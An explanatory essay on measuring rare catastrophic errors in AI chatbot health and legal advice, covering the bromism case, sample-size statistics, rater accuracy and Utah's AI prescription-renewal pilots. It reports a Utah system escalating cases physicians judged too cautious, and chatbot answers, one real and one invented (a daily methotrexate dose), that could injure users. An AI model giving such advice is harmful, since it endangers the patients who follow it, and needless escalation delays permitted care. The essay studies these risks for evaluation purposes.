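# Rare catastrophic errors in high-volume AI advice and the limits of rating answers one at a time

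## Rare errors, high volume and rating one answer at a time

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT now answer questions about medicine, law and personal safety for hundreds of millions of people. Developers commonly check these answers by per-sample rating, which means drawing a sample, having a physician or another AI model score each answer from its text alone, and summarising the scores. Most answers score well, but much of the harm may come from a very small share that are disastrously wrong. A catastrophic error is an answer that, if followed, could plausibly lead to death, permanent injury or an irreversible legal or financial loss. The catastrophic-error rate, p, is the share of all answers in real use that are catastrophic errors, and a developer can have excellent scores and still have little idea what it is.

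One case of harm after such advice began with table salt. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric or medical history who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal upper limit of 7.3.

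As he improved, the man explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that all the advice concerned sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, and he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. This caused bromism, or chronic bromide poisoning, which may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable without medication two weeks after he left.

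Nobody knows what ChatGPT told the man, whether he mentioned food, or whether he passed over a warning, because the physicians never had his conversation log. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and the physicians thought the answer probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Their test shows that the model could produce such an answer, but not that the man received one.

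The statement "bromide can replace chloride" is true in some settings. *Bromide of Sodium* (1871) includes advice from Meredith Clymer, a New York doctor who recommended the compound for epilepsy partly because it tastes like common salt and can replace it in food. A reader who checks the chemistry will find little wrong with the statement, but it was dangerous because of what this man meant to do with the information.

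The answer was a catastrophic error if it recommended bromide as a food, or left that reading open to someone who had asked about his diet. He recovered, and bromism is often fully reversible once the patient stops taking bromide, but the definition depends on what could plausibly follow. A man who hallucinates, refuses water and runs from his doctors could easily have come to lasting harm.

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any condition. The models have since improved. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four chatbots and found that none repeated the mistake, although the answers left things out. This result is encouraging for the salt question,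 but it is very weak evidence about the thousands of other questions on which a chatbot might very occasionally go badly wrong.

### How often a rare error recurs

By July 2026, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* put the January figure at 230 million. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published that January, reported more than 40 million people a day and said health care made up over 5% of all ChatGPT messages. In the United States, seven in ten health conversations took place outside clinic hours, when a doctor is harder to reach for a second opinion.

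These figures are OpenAI's own, but independent research also finds that health is a leading use. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by 65,689 American adults. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations, more than any other. The two percentages may differ because the participants were volunteers from one country, and the study counted conversations while OpenAI counted messages.

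Law comes up less often, and the evidence on it comes from panels and surveys. In the Rutgers data, 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law, and 53% of those, or about 4% of all conversations, concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in Britain between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 16.3% of those 1,428 had used a chatbot for help with it. They asked about matters including evictions, dismissals, debts and court procedure.

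Suppose each of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health every day receives one answer. If one answer in ten thousand were a catastrophic error, ChatGPT would make 4,000 such errors a day on health alone. If the rate were one in a million, it would make 40 a day, or about 14,600 a year. Both rates are illustrative, not measured. At the lower rate, someone who asked one health question a day would wait about 2,700 years, on average, to get a catastrophic error. Almost everyone would therefore have a good experience of the system, even though it made more than one such error an hour.

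The assumption of one answer each is cautious, since OpenAI also reports billions of health messages a week. But 4,000 catastrophic errors would not cause 4,000 injuries, because many people ignore the advice they get or check it elsewhere. In the British survey, only 6% of chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone, and the average user had drawn on 3.7 sources. There is less sign of checking inside the conversations. In the political conversations that the Rutgers researchers studied, users asked for evidence in only 0.22% and introduced a source from elsewhere in only 0.36%, though people may also check without telling the chatbot.

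### How per-sample rating works

A rater scores the answers. It can be a human rater, often a physician when the subject is medicine, or a model rater, which is an AI model with instructions for scoring. The rater reads a question and then marks an answer on a fixed scale, say from 1 to 5, picks the better of two answers, or scores an answer with a rubric, a list of criteria that carry points. A rubric for a question about chest pain might award five points for telling the user to call an ambulance and two for asking how long the pain has lasted, and take points away for a false reassurance. The rubric score is the points earned as a share of the points available.

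OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries judge whether example answers are accurate, clear, complete, appropriately cautious and useful. They had reviewed more than 700,000 answers by June 2026. Few medical publishers could match this effort, but it covers less than 2% of the number of answers that 40 million people would receive in a single day. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same mismatch in general terms. A developer might evaluate a model on thousands of examples, while the released model might process billions of queries a day. The paper concludes that evaluations could easily miss rare behaviours.

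Scores affect a model at two points, the first of which is training. Developers can adjust a chatbot towards the answers raters prefer, commonly by training a second model to predict those preferences and using its predictions as a reward. OpenAI also turns the physicians' feedback into rubrics, which researchers use to measure where a model still needs work. When raters do not mark down an error, the developer has no reason to train against it, and training may even reinforce it if the answer otherwise reads well.

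The second point is release, when a developer typically compares the new model's summary score with that of its predecessor or with human work. OpenAI had one group of physicians answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel then compared their answers with the models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users received, above both the physicians and the older models, and found that it missed warning signs and needed referrals less often.

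Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical professionals, OpenAI had physicians test 6,924 conversations in their daily work. They rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, TechTarget reported. OpenAI also built a benchmark, HealthBench Professional. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*, it consists of physician-written conversations, with several stages of physician adjudication and filtering for quality, representativeness and difficulty. When OpenAI launched its wider health feature in July 2026, it said every GPT-5.6 model had beaten GPT-5.5 on this benchmark. It did not name a minimum score for releasing the feature.

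There is no reason to doubt that these results reflect real improvement. But physicians did not rate the other 0.4% of responses safe and accurate. That is about 28 conversations if each counts once, and the percentage alone does not show whether they contained 28 clumsy omissions or 27 clumsy omissions and one lethal dose. OpenAI also runs automated monitors on real traffic, and it reported that the share of health answers with at least one flagged factual issue had fallen by 71% in two months. That figure has the same limitation, because an answer with a wrong date counts the same as one with a wrong dose.

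### Apparent, rated and actual harm

Separating three quantities helps show what a score can and cannot capture. Apparent harm is how harmful an answer looks. Rated harm is the harm score a rater gives it. Actual harm is the harm people suffer because they received it.

Methotrexate is a drug for rheumatoid arthritis that patients take once a week. Patients who take it daily by mistake can suffer bone marrow failure and die. In an invented example, a woman with a new prescription for methotrexate asks a chatbot how to take her tablets. The answer is polite and well organised. It tells her to take one tablet a day with water, go easy on alcohol, and call the doctor about any fever or mouth sores.

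The apparent harm is close to nil because the answer looks like a pharmacy leaflet and contains sensible warnings. Suppose a rater scores harm from 0 (none) to 4 (potentially fatal). The rater notices that the answer leaves out folic acid, a vitamin that doctors usually prescribe alongside the drug, but misses the words "a day", so the rated harm is 1. The actual harm is zero if the woman follows the label on the box, which tells her to take the tablets once a week, but she may die if she trusts the chatbot instead.

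A better rater would have correctly given the answer a 4. Even that score would not match the actual harm, because the answer would not harm most of its readers. The salt case is similar. An answer that lists bromide as a substitute for chloride does not harm someone who wants a cleaning product, but it led to one man's admission to a psychiatric ward.

### Expected harm

If actual harm varies so much from one reader to the next, what should a developer try to reduce? The natural candidate is expected harm, the average actual harm per answer. One lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by its severity, and adds up the results:

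expected harm = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₖsₖ

Here qᵢ is the probability that an answer drawn at random from all those given in real use leads to outcome i, and sᵢ is the severity of that outcome. The table shows a hypothetical example with a million answers.

| Outcome | Answers per million | Severity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 999,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A day of illness | 990 | 1 | 990 |
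| A hospital stay | 9 | 100 | 900 |
| A death | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The contributions from the million answers add up to 11,890, so the expected harm is about 0.012 per answer. Each answer did harm of 0, 1, 100 or 10,000. Expected harm is a property of the whole stream of answers, so reading any single answer, however closely, can't reveal it. One death accounts for 84% of the total, so removing the answer that led to it would cut expected harm by 84% even with the other 999,999 answers unchanged.

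The result depends on the severity weights, which are a judgement. If a death counted as 1,000 instead of 10,000, deaths would account for about 35% of the total, which is still a large share for one answer in a million. The total also leaves out benefits, which may be large. For example, OpenAI tells of a woman in Indonesia who suddenly lost her vision and went to hospital after ChatGPT warned her daughter of a possible stroke. A high expected harm therefore would not prove that people are worse off with the chatbot than without it.

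In principle, a good rater can estimate the chance of each outcome for each answer, and the average of those estimates over a representative sample is an estimate of expected harm. In practice, the rater would need facts that the text does not contain, such as what else the user takes, whether the user will read the label, and how many other people will receive the same advice. The average would also be only as good as the sample and the rater's ability to spot the rare answers that could do the gravest harm.

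Such a process could miss the methotrexate answer in four ways. The answer might not be in the sample. If it was, the rater might not recognise the error. A rater who did recognise it might have to use a scale so compressed that a fatal dose scores barely worse than an unhelpful paragraph. And even the lowest possible mark might barely change an average over thousands of good answers.

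## How many answers must be checked

Even a perfect rater can't flag an answer that isn't in the sample. The calculations below isolate this problem by assuming a random sample of answers from real use and a rater who flags every catastrophic error and nothing else. Real raters miss some errors, so the resulting numbers are closer to minimums than to estimates.

### The chance of seeing at least one error

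If p is the catastrophic-error rate, a random answer is free of catastrophic error with probability 1 − p. If the answers are also independent, so that an error in one does not change the chance of an error in another, these probabilities multiply, and all n answers in a sample are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one error is what remains:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

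If p is 1 in 10,000, one of the illustrative rates from the previous section, a random sample of 1,000 answers has a 9.5% chance of containing a catastrophic error. A random sample as large as OpenAI's 6,924 test conversations for ChatGPT for Clinicians would have an even chance of containing none.

To have a 95% chance of seeing an error, the developer needs enough answers to bring the chance of a clean sample down to 5%:

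(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For p = 1 in 10,000 the exact result is 29,956 answers, or about 30,000.

The same equation gives an upper bound on p when a rater has checked n answers and found no catastrophic error. If p were above 3/n, the chance of finding none would have been less than 5%, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on p. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues stated the rule for samples of more than 30 and urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report lists no complications.

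*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that puts low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack in ordinary beds without heart monitors. None of the first 100 comes to harm. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%, which would be alarming for patients the hospital considers low-risk.

The 95% means that someone who applies the rule to many samples will get a bound at or above the true rate p at least 95% of the time. The probability that p lies below the bound in a particular case may not be 95%, because it also depends on what one knew about p before sampling.

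Passing such a test is harder than the formula suggests. If a developer wants to show that p is below 1 in 10,000, and the true rate is half that, 1 in 20,000, a sample of 30,000 answers will still contain at least one catastrophic error 78% of the time. A single error raises the upper bound to about 1 in 6,300. To stay under the limit with one error, the developer would have needed about 47,000 answers.

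### Finding, estimating and comparing

Finding one error tells a developer that such errors occur, but little about how often. If p is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 answers contains three errors on average. If the sample contains exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400, a fourteenfold range.

Estimating the error rate p takes many more answers. The estimate is the number of errors divided by n, the number of answers checked, and its standard error (its typical distance from the true value) is √(p(1 − p)/n). Relative to p, the standard error is about 1/√(np) when p is small. Since np is the expected number of errors, relative precision depends almost entirely on how many errors the rater finds. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 errors, which means checking about 1 million answers if p is 1 in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval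 would still extend about 20% either side of the estimate.

Developers often care less about the rate itself than about whether a new model is safer than the old one. Let p₁ be the old rate and p₂ the new one. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each model:

n per model ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would wrongly report a difference between two equally safe models 5% of the time. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. If the new model halves the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the formula gives about 470,000 answers per model.

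| Task at p = 1 in 10,000 | Answers to check | Errors expected | Rating time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| See at least one error, with 95% probability | 30,000 | 3 | 5,000 hours |
| Estimate p with a 10% relative standard error | 1,000,000 | 100 | 167,000 hours |
| Detect that a new model has halved p | 470,000 per model | 47 and 24 | 157,000 hours for both models |

A physician working on nothing else for 2,000 hours a year would need two and a half years for the first task and more than 80 for the second. A large company could afford the first. If OpenAI's 700,000 physician-reviewed answers had all come from one model and been a random sample of real use, they would be more than enough for the first task but too few for the other two.

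If a developer compares the two models on only 30,000 answers each, the old model would make three catastrophic errors on average and the safer one 1.5. By chance, the safer model would make at least as many of these errors as the old one in about 32% of such comparisons, and more in about 17%.

All of these sample sizes are inversely proportional to p. If one answer in a million contains a catastrophic error, the first task requires 3 million answers and 500,000 hours of a physician's time. Models could rate 3 million answers quickly and cheaply, but the calculation holds only if they recognise every catastrophic error, and nobody has shown that they do.

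### The Utah prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system, from the health technology company Doctronic, legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Patients prove their identity, photograph the label of their current medicine, and answer a chatbot's questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. The system also checks a national pharmacy database, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

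Each decision is only about whether this patient should have more of this drug. A catastrophic error might be renewing a blood thinner for someone with signs of internal bleeding.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases of physician review (Schedule B, part 3C). In Phase 1, physicians review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase 2, they review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase 3, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The 250 is a total across all drugs, although some accounts describe it as a quota for each class of drug.

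If each patient counts as one case and physicians find no serious error in the first 250, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2%, or about 1 in 83, on the rate of serious errors. If they find none in all 1,250, the bound falls to 0.24%, or about 1 in 420. The true rate may be far lower, but finding no serious errors in the first two phases could not rule out a rate of 0.24%, which would mean 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals.

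Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample of cases in Phase 2. If that is right, the company would review only about 350 patients across the two phases, and the bound would be 0.86%.

The monthly samples in Phase 3 would add evidence slowly. If the system handled a hypothetical 10,000 renewals a month, physicians would review 500 to 1,000 of them. At that rate, 30,000 reviews would take two and a half to five years, but the agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended only once, by up to 12 more.

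In May 2026, Utah published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician approved 97% of the renewal recommendations. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

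These figures are respectable for a new system, and the caution is welcome. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. But Fierce Healthcare noted that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians did the reviewing. An agreement rate also doesn't measure how often the system makes catastrophic errors. If there were 250 cases, the system recommended about 180 renewals, including about five that neither physician approved. Safety depends on how bad those five were and how many like them would appear among the next 100,000 renewals.

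About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that there had been no serious safety incidents and that the disagreements ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. That is reassuring about common problems, but a few hundred cases would probably contain no catastrophic error even if p were 1 in 1,000. The American College of Physicians (ACP) made a similar point in June, writing that agreement rates do not by themselves establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

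In Utah's second pilot, a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The second threshold allows up to nine disagreements. A system that made an average of one catastrophic error in every 200 renewals, and that physicians otherwise always agreed with, would pass it about 97% of the time. Under the threshold as stated, a potentially lethal renewal counts the same as any other disagreement, though officials would presumably step in if they saw one.

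In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic programme immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a licensed physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. This is a good reply about patients in Phase 1, but it does not settle how much evidence the state should want before physicians stop approving renewals in advance. The sample sizes matter a great deal for that decision.

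In July physicians were still reviewing every Doctronic order, and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). By October Utah's programme had grown, and Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, listed four pilots: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. It is unclear whether Doctronic has left Phase 1 since July.

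There is also a case for letting the pilot continue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed, and easier refills might prevent some of those deaths. It also notes that clinicians in ordinary practice often approve refills from a queue, with little review of the individual patient. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often that process goes catastrophically wrong, which makes a bound of 0.24% harder to judge.

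But the same memorandum says the office cannot yet describe the system's safety with confidence, partly because patients choose whether to use it. If the early users are healthier or more careful than later ones, the first 1,250 cases are not a random sample of future cases, and checking more cases from similar people would not fix the problem.

### When errors come in clusters

So far each answer has counted as a separate piece of evidence. In practice, a developer might write 300 test questions, ask the model each one 100 times, and have a rater score all 30,000 answers. Those answers are not enough to rule out a bad-answer rate of 1 in 10,000, because a model that answers a question badly once is likely to do so again.

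Statisticians measure this tendency with the within-question correlation, ρ. When errors are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that a second answer to a question is an error, given that the first one was. If each question has m ratings and there are N ratings in all, the number of independent ratings that would carry the same information is:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of the estimated rate. When ρ = 0, it equals 1 and the effective sample size is the full 30,000 ratings. When ρ = 1, all 100 answers to a question have the same result, so 99 of them add no information and the effective sample size is 300.

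If ρ = 0.5, for example, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, and the 30,000 ratings are worth about 600 independent ones. Finding no errors then gives an upper bound of roughly 1 in 200 on the error rate, fifty times higher than the 1 in 10,000 that would apply if all 30,000 ratings were independent.

Asking each question more often would hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of questions divided by ρ, which is 300/0.5 = 600, and 100 repeats already come close to that limit. With the same number of ratings, the developer would learn far more about p from 30,000 different questions asked once each.

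Different questions can share a cause of failure. A model that has the wrong dosing interval for methotrexate may recommend a fatal dose to a patient asking about arthritis, a daughter asking for her mother and a nurse asking about a missed tablet. A spreadsheet would list these as three separate questions, although the answers all depend on the same fact.

Clustering affects the Utah pilot too. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Renewals for the same patient rely on the same medical history, including any gaps in it, so counting renewals instead of patients would overstate the evidence.

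The agreement also covers about 190 drugs, so 1,250 patients would give an average of only six or seven cases per drug. One of the drugs was flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause fatal heart rhythms in some patients. A few cases without errors would provide almost no evidence about the risk of renewing flecainide automatically.

In its May memorandum, the state's AI office proposed removing flecainide after members of the pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns about several drugs. It also proposed screening questions for blood thinners and tighter limits on steroids. The doctors and pharmacists already knew, without a sample, that these drugs were risky. Using such knowledge to choose cases can make a review far more informative than random sampling.

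### When the model changes

A clean sample is evidence about the model version that produced it. Twenty physicians working full time would need a little over four years to rate the 1 million answers required for a precise estimate of p, and the developer would have replaced the model long before they finished. The same team could rate 30,000 answers in about six weeks, which is fast enough to be useful but still slow if new versions arrive every month or two.

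In Utah, Schedule B provides for regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety settings, and for feeding clinical outcomes back into its training. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians judged some escalations too cautious. This may well help patients who waited needlessly for a physician. But the system would then approve cases it used to escalate, and its earlier clean record contains no automatic approvals of those cases.

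TechTarget reports that the law professor Michelle Mello has warned of the same problem. Once an institution has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the same scrutiny. After an update, a regulator can restart the count at zero, which is expensive, or assume that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, which requires separate evidence.

### Earlier results on software and vehicles

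In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined this problem for software of the kind that controls aircraft. A common target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Ten thousand computers running in parallel would still need 34 years.

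Butler and Finelli also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If each version fails one time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only one time in a million. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and confirming that joint failures are that rare takes about as much testing as measuring the rate directly. The same objection applies when a developer has a second AI model check the first one's answers and multiplies the two error rates.

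Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They found that an observer who starts with no useful information and sees a program run for some time without failure should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failure.

The same argument applies to answers. If every value of p is equally likely at first, then after n clean answers the probability that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, this is just over one half. An observer who knows only that 30,000 answers were clean should therefore put the chance that the next 30,000 are all clean at about one half. A popular chatbot can give that many health answers in a minute or two.

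In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the same rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars.

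AI answers are much faster to collect than test miles were, since a chatbot can produce 30,000 almost at once. But a dangerous answer is harder to recognise than a death on the road, and few people are qualified to do it. The target may also be less strict. An error rate of 1 in 100,000 would be intolerable for flights, but it might be acceptable for medical answers if the alternative is no advice or worse advice. A developer could rule out a higher rate by checking 300,000 answers, though this would be expensive.

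### Using what is already known

These calculations assume that nothing is known about the model beforehand, but developers know how earlier versions behaved, what the model learned in training, and which safeguards surround it. With Bayesian statistics, they can express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and update it as results come in.

In the simplest case, the prior evidence is equivalent to b clean answers. After n new clean answers, the 95% upper bound is about 3/(b + n). If b is 20,000, the developer needs only 10,000 new clean answers to reach a bound of 1 in 10,000. If the prior is sound, p has a 95% probability of lying below this bound.

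Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that real prior information is especially valuable when a sample contains no events, partly because supposedly neutral priors give conflicting estimates. After 30,000 clean answers, a prior that treats all error rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of about 1 in 30,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 1 in 60,000. At 40 million answers a day, that is the difference between about 1,330 and 670 catastrophic errors daily. Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious upper bound can mislead when people use it in later calculations as if it were the best estimate. They prefer a candid estimate to a conservative one, which seems right if the prior information is good.

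For an updated model, the obvious source of b is the previous version. Suppose raters found no catastrophic error in 100,000 answers from that version. A developer might count each of them as one fifth of a new answer, which gives b = 20,000. If both versions have clean records, the results contain very little information about how similar the versions are, so the developer has to base the weight on knowledge of what the update changed. A developer who is eager to release will be tempted to set it high.

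A single discount also leaves out the most important possibility, that the update introduced a new fault. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that p is still one in a million, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the update raised it to 1 in 1,000. If the developer checks 3,000 answers and finds no catastrophic errors, the probability of the fault falls from 5% to about 0.3%, a large reduction that doesn't require checking 30,000 answers.

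If the possible fault instead produces an error in 1 answer out of 20,000, the same 3,000 clean answers lower the probability that the fault exists from 5% to only 4.3%. The test can rule out faults that would probably have appeared in 3,000 answers, but it barely changes what the developer should believe about rarer ones. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that a short test can leave someone confident that failures are extremely rare only if they were nearly that confident before it.

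Prior evidence can therefore replace a large part of the testing, but only under fairly strict conditions. It must come from the same kinds of questions and users, and from a version of the model similar enough that its record still applies. Someone has to set the prior before seeing the new results, and the prior must allow a realistic chance that the update made things worse. Most importantly, the evidence behind the prior must be strong enough to support a claim about very rare errors. For example, ten thousand clean answers from last year's model are too few to justify a prior belief that p is below one in a million.

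Evidence of that strength sometimes comes from how a system works. Methotrexate, for example, is not on Utah's list of permitted drugs. If ordinary software checks every renewal against the list, engineers can inspect that check and be nearly certain, without sampling any cases, that the system will never renew methotrexate. A general chatbot has no list of permitted answers. Its developer can add filters for known dangers, but for everything else the prior must come mostly from earlier models and from tests too small to detect the rarest errors.

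## What raters miss when serious errors are rare

The sample sizes in the previous section assumed a rater who flags every catastrophic error and nothing else. Sensitivity and specificity measure how far a real rater falls short of this. Sensitivity is the share of catastrophic errors that the rater flags, and specificity is the share of all other answers that the rater leaves unflagged.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers is a catastrophic error, so a million answers include 100 of them. A rater with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which many developers would be glad to have, catches 80 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 answers, or 9,999. Only 80 of its 10,079 flags are correct, or about 0.8%.

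A developer who treated every flag as a real error would put the error rate at about 1%, a hundred times too high, but dismissing the flags as noise would mean ignoring 80 potentially lethal answers. False alarms far outnumber the real errors flagged because harmless answers are so much more common. For half of the flags to be right, the rater could raise only one false alarm in every 12,500 harmless answers, a specificity of 99.992%.

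Because raters miss some errors, a clean record is also weaker evidence that catastrophic errors are rare. If physicians check every flag and confirm no catastrophic error in n answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of 3/(n × sensitivity) instead of 3/n. With a sensitivity of 80%, 30,000 clean answers rule out rates above 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if raters caught every error.

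### Correcting the flag rate

If a developer knows the rater's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra can recover the true rate from the flags. The share of answers that the rater flags, called the apparent rate, has two parts:

apparent rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the real errors that the rater catches and the second is the false alarms. Solving for p gives:

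p = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the apparent rate is 1.0079%, so the numerator is 0.0079% and the denominator is 0.79. Dividing them gives 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate.

The numerator is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers, so misjudging the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point in either direction makes the estimate worthless. If the developer believes the specificity is 98.9% when it is really 99%, the formula gives about −1,170 catastrophic errors per million answers, which is impossible. If the developer believes it is 99.1%, the formula gives about 1,360 per million, nearly 14 times the truth.

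Developers estimate specificity with a calibration set, a collection of answers that both humans and the model rater have judged. About 38,000 harmless answers would pin down a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a point with 95% confidence, but that is the very margin that produced the two absurd results. The estimate turns negative once the developer understates specificity by more than 0.0079 points. To keep the margin of error below that, the calibration set needs m harmless answers, where:

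1.96 × √(0.99 × 0.01 / m) = 0.000079, so m ≈ 6.1 million

Physicians would need about a million hours to label that many answers at ten minutes each. If they drew the answers at random from real use, they would find about 600 catastrophic errors and could estimate p without the model rater.

Even if the rater's specificity were known exactly, one million answers would be too few to estimate the rate of serious errors reliably. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 100 from one such sample to the next by chance alone, which is more than the 80 real errors the rater caught.

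Sensitivity can be estimated much less precisely in this formula. Twenty-five known catastrophic errors would be enough to keep its contribution to the uncertainty at about 10% of p. But a random sample would need about 250,000 answers to contain 25 such errors, so in practice someone has to write them or search for them.

### Recent work on model raters

Researchers have recently adapted such corrections to the use of large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) as raters, which they call LLM-as-a-judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval to the Rogan–Gladen estimate that reflects uncertainty about both the rater and the sample. In one of their examples, the rater recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and about 200 calibration answers give an interval narrower than 10 percentage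 points. This is useful for learning whether a model is right 60% or 80% of the time, but 10 percentage points is a thousand times the p in the example above.

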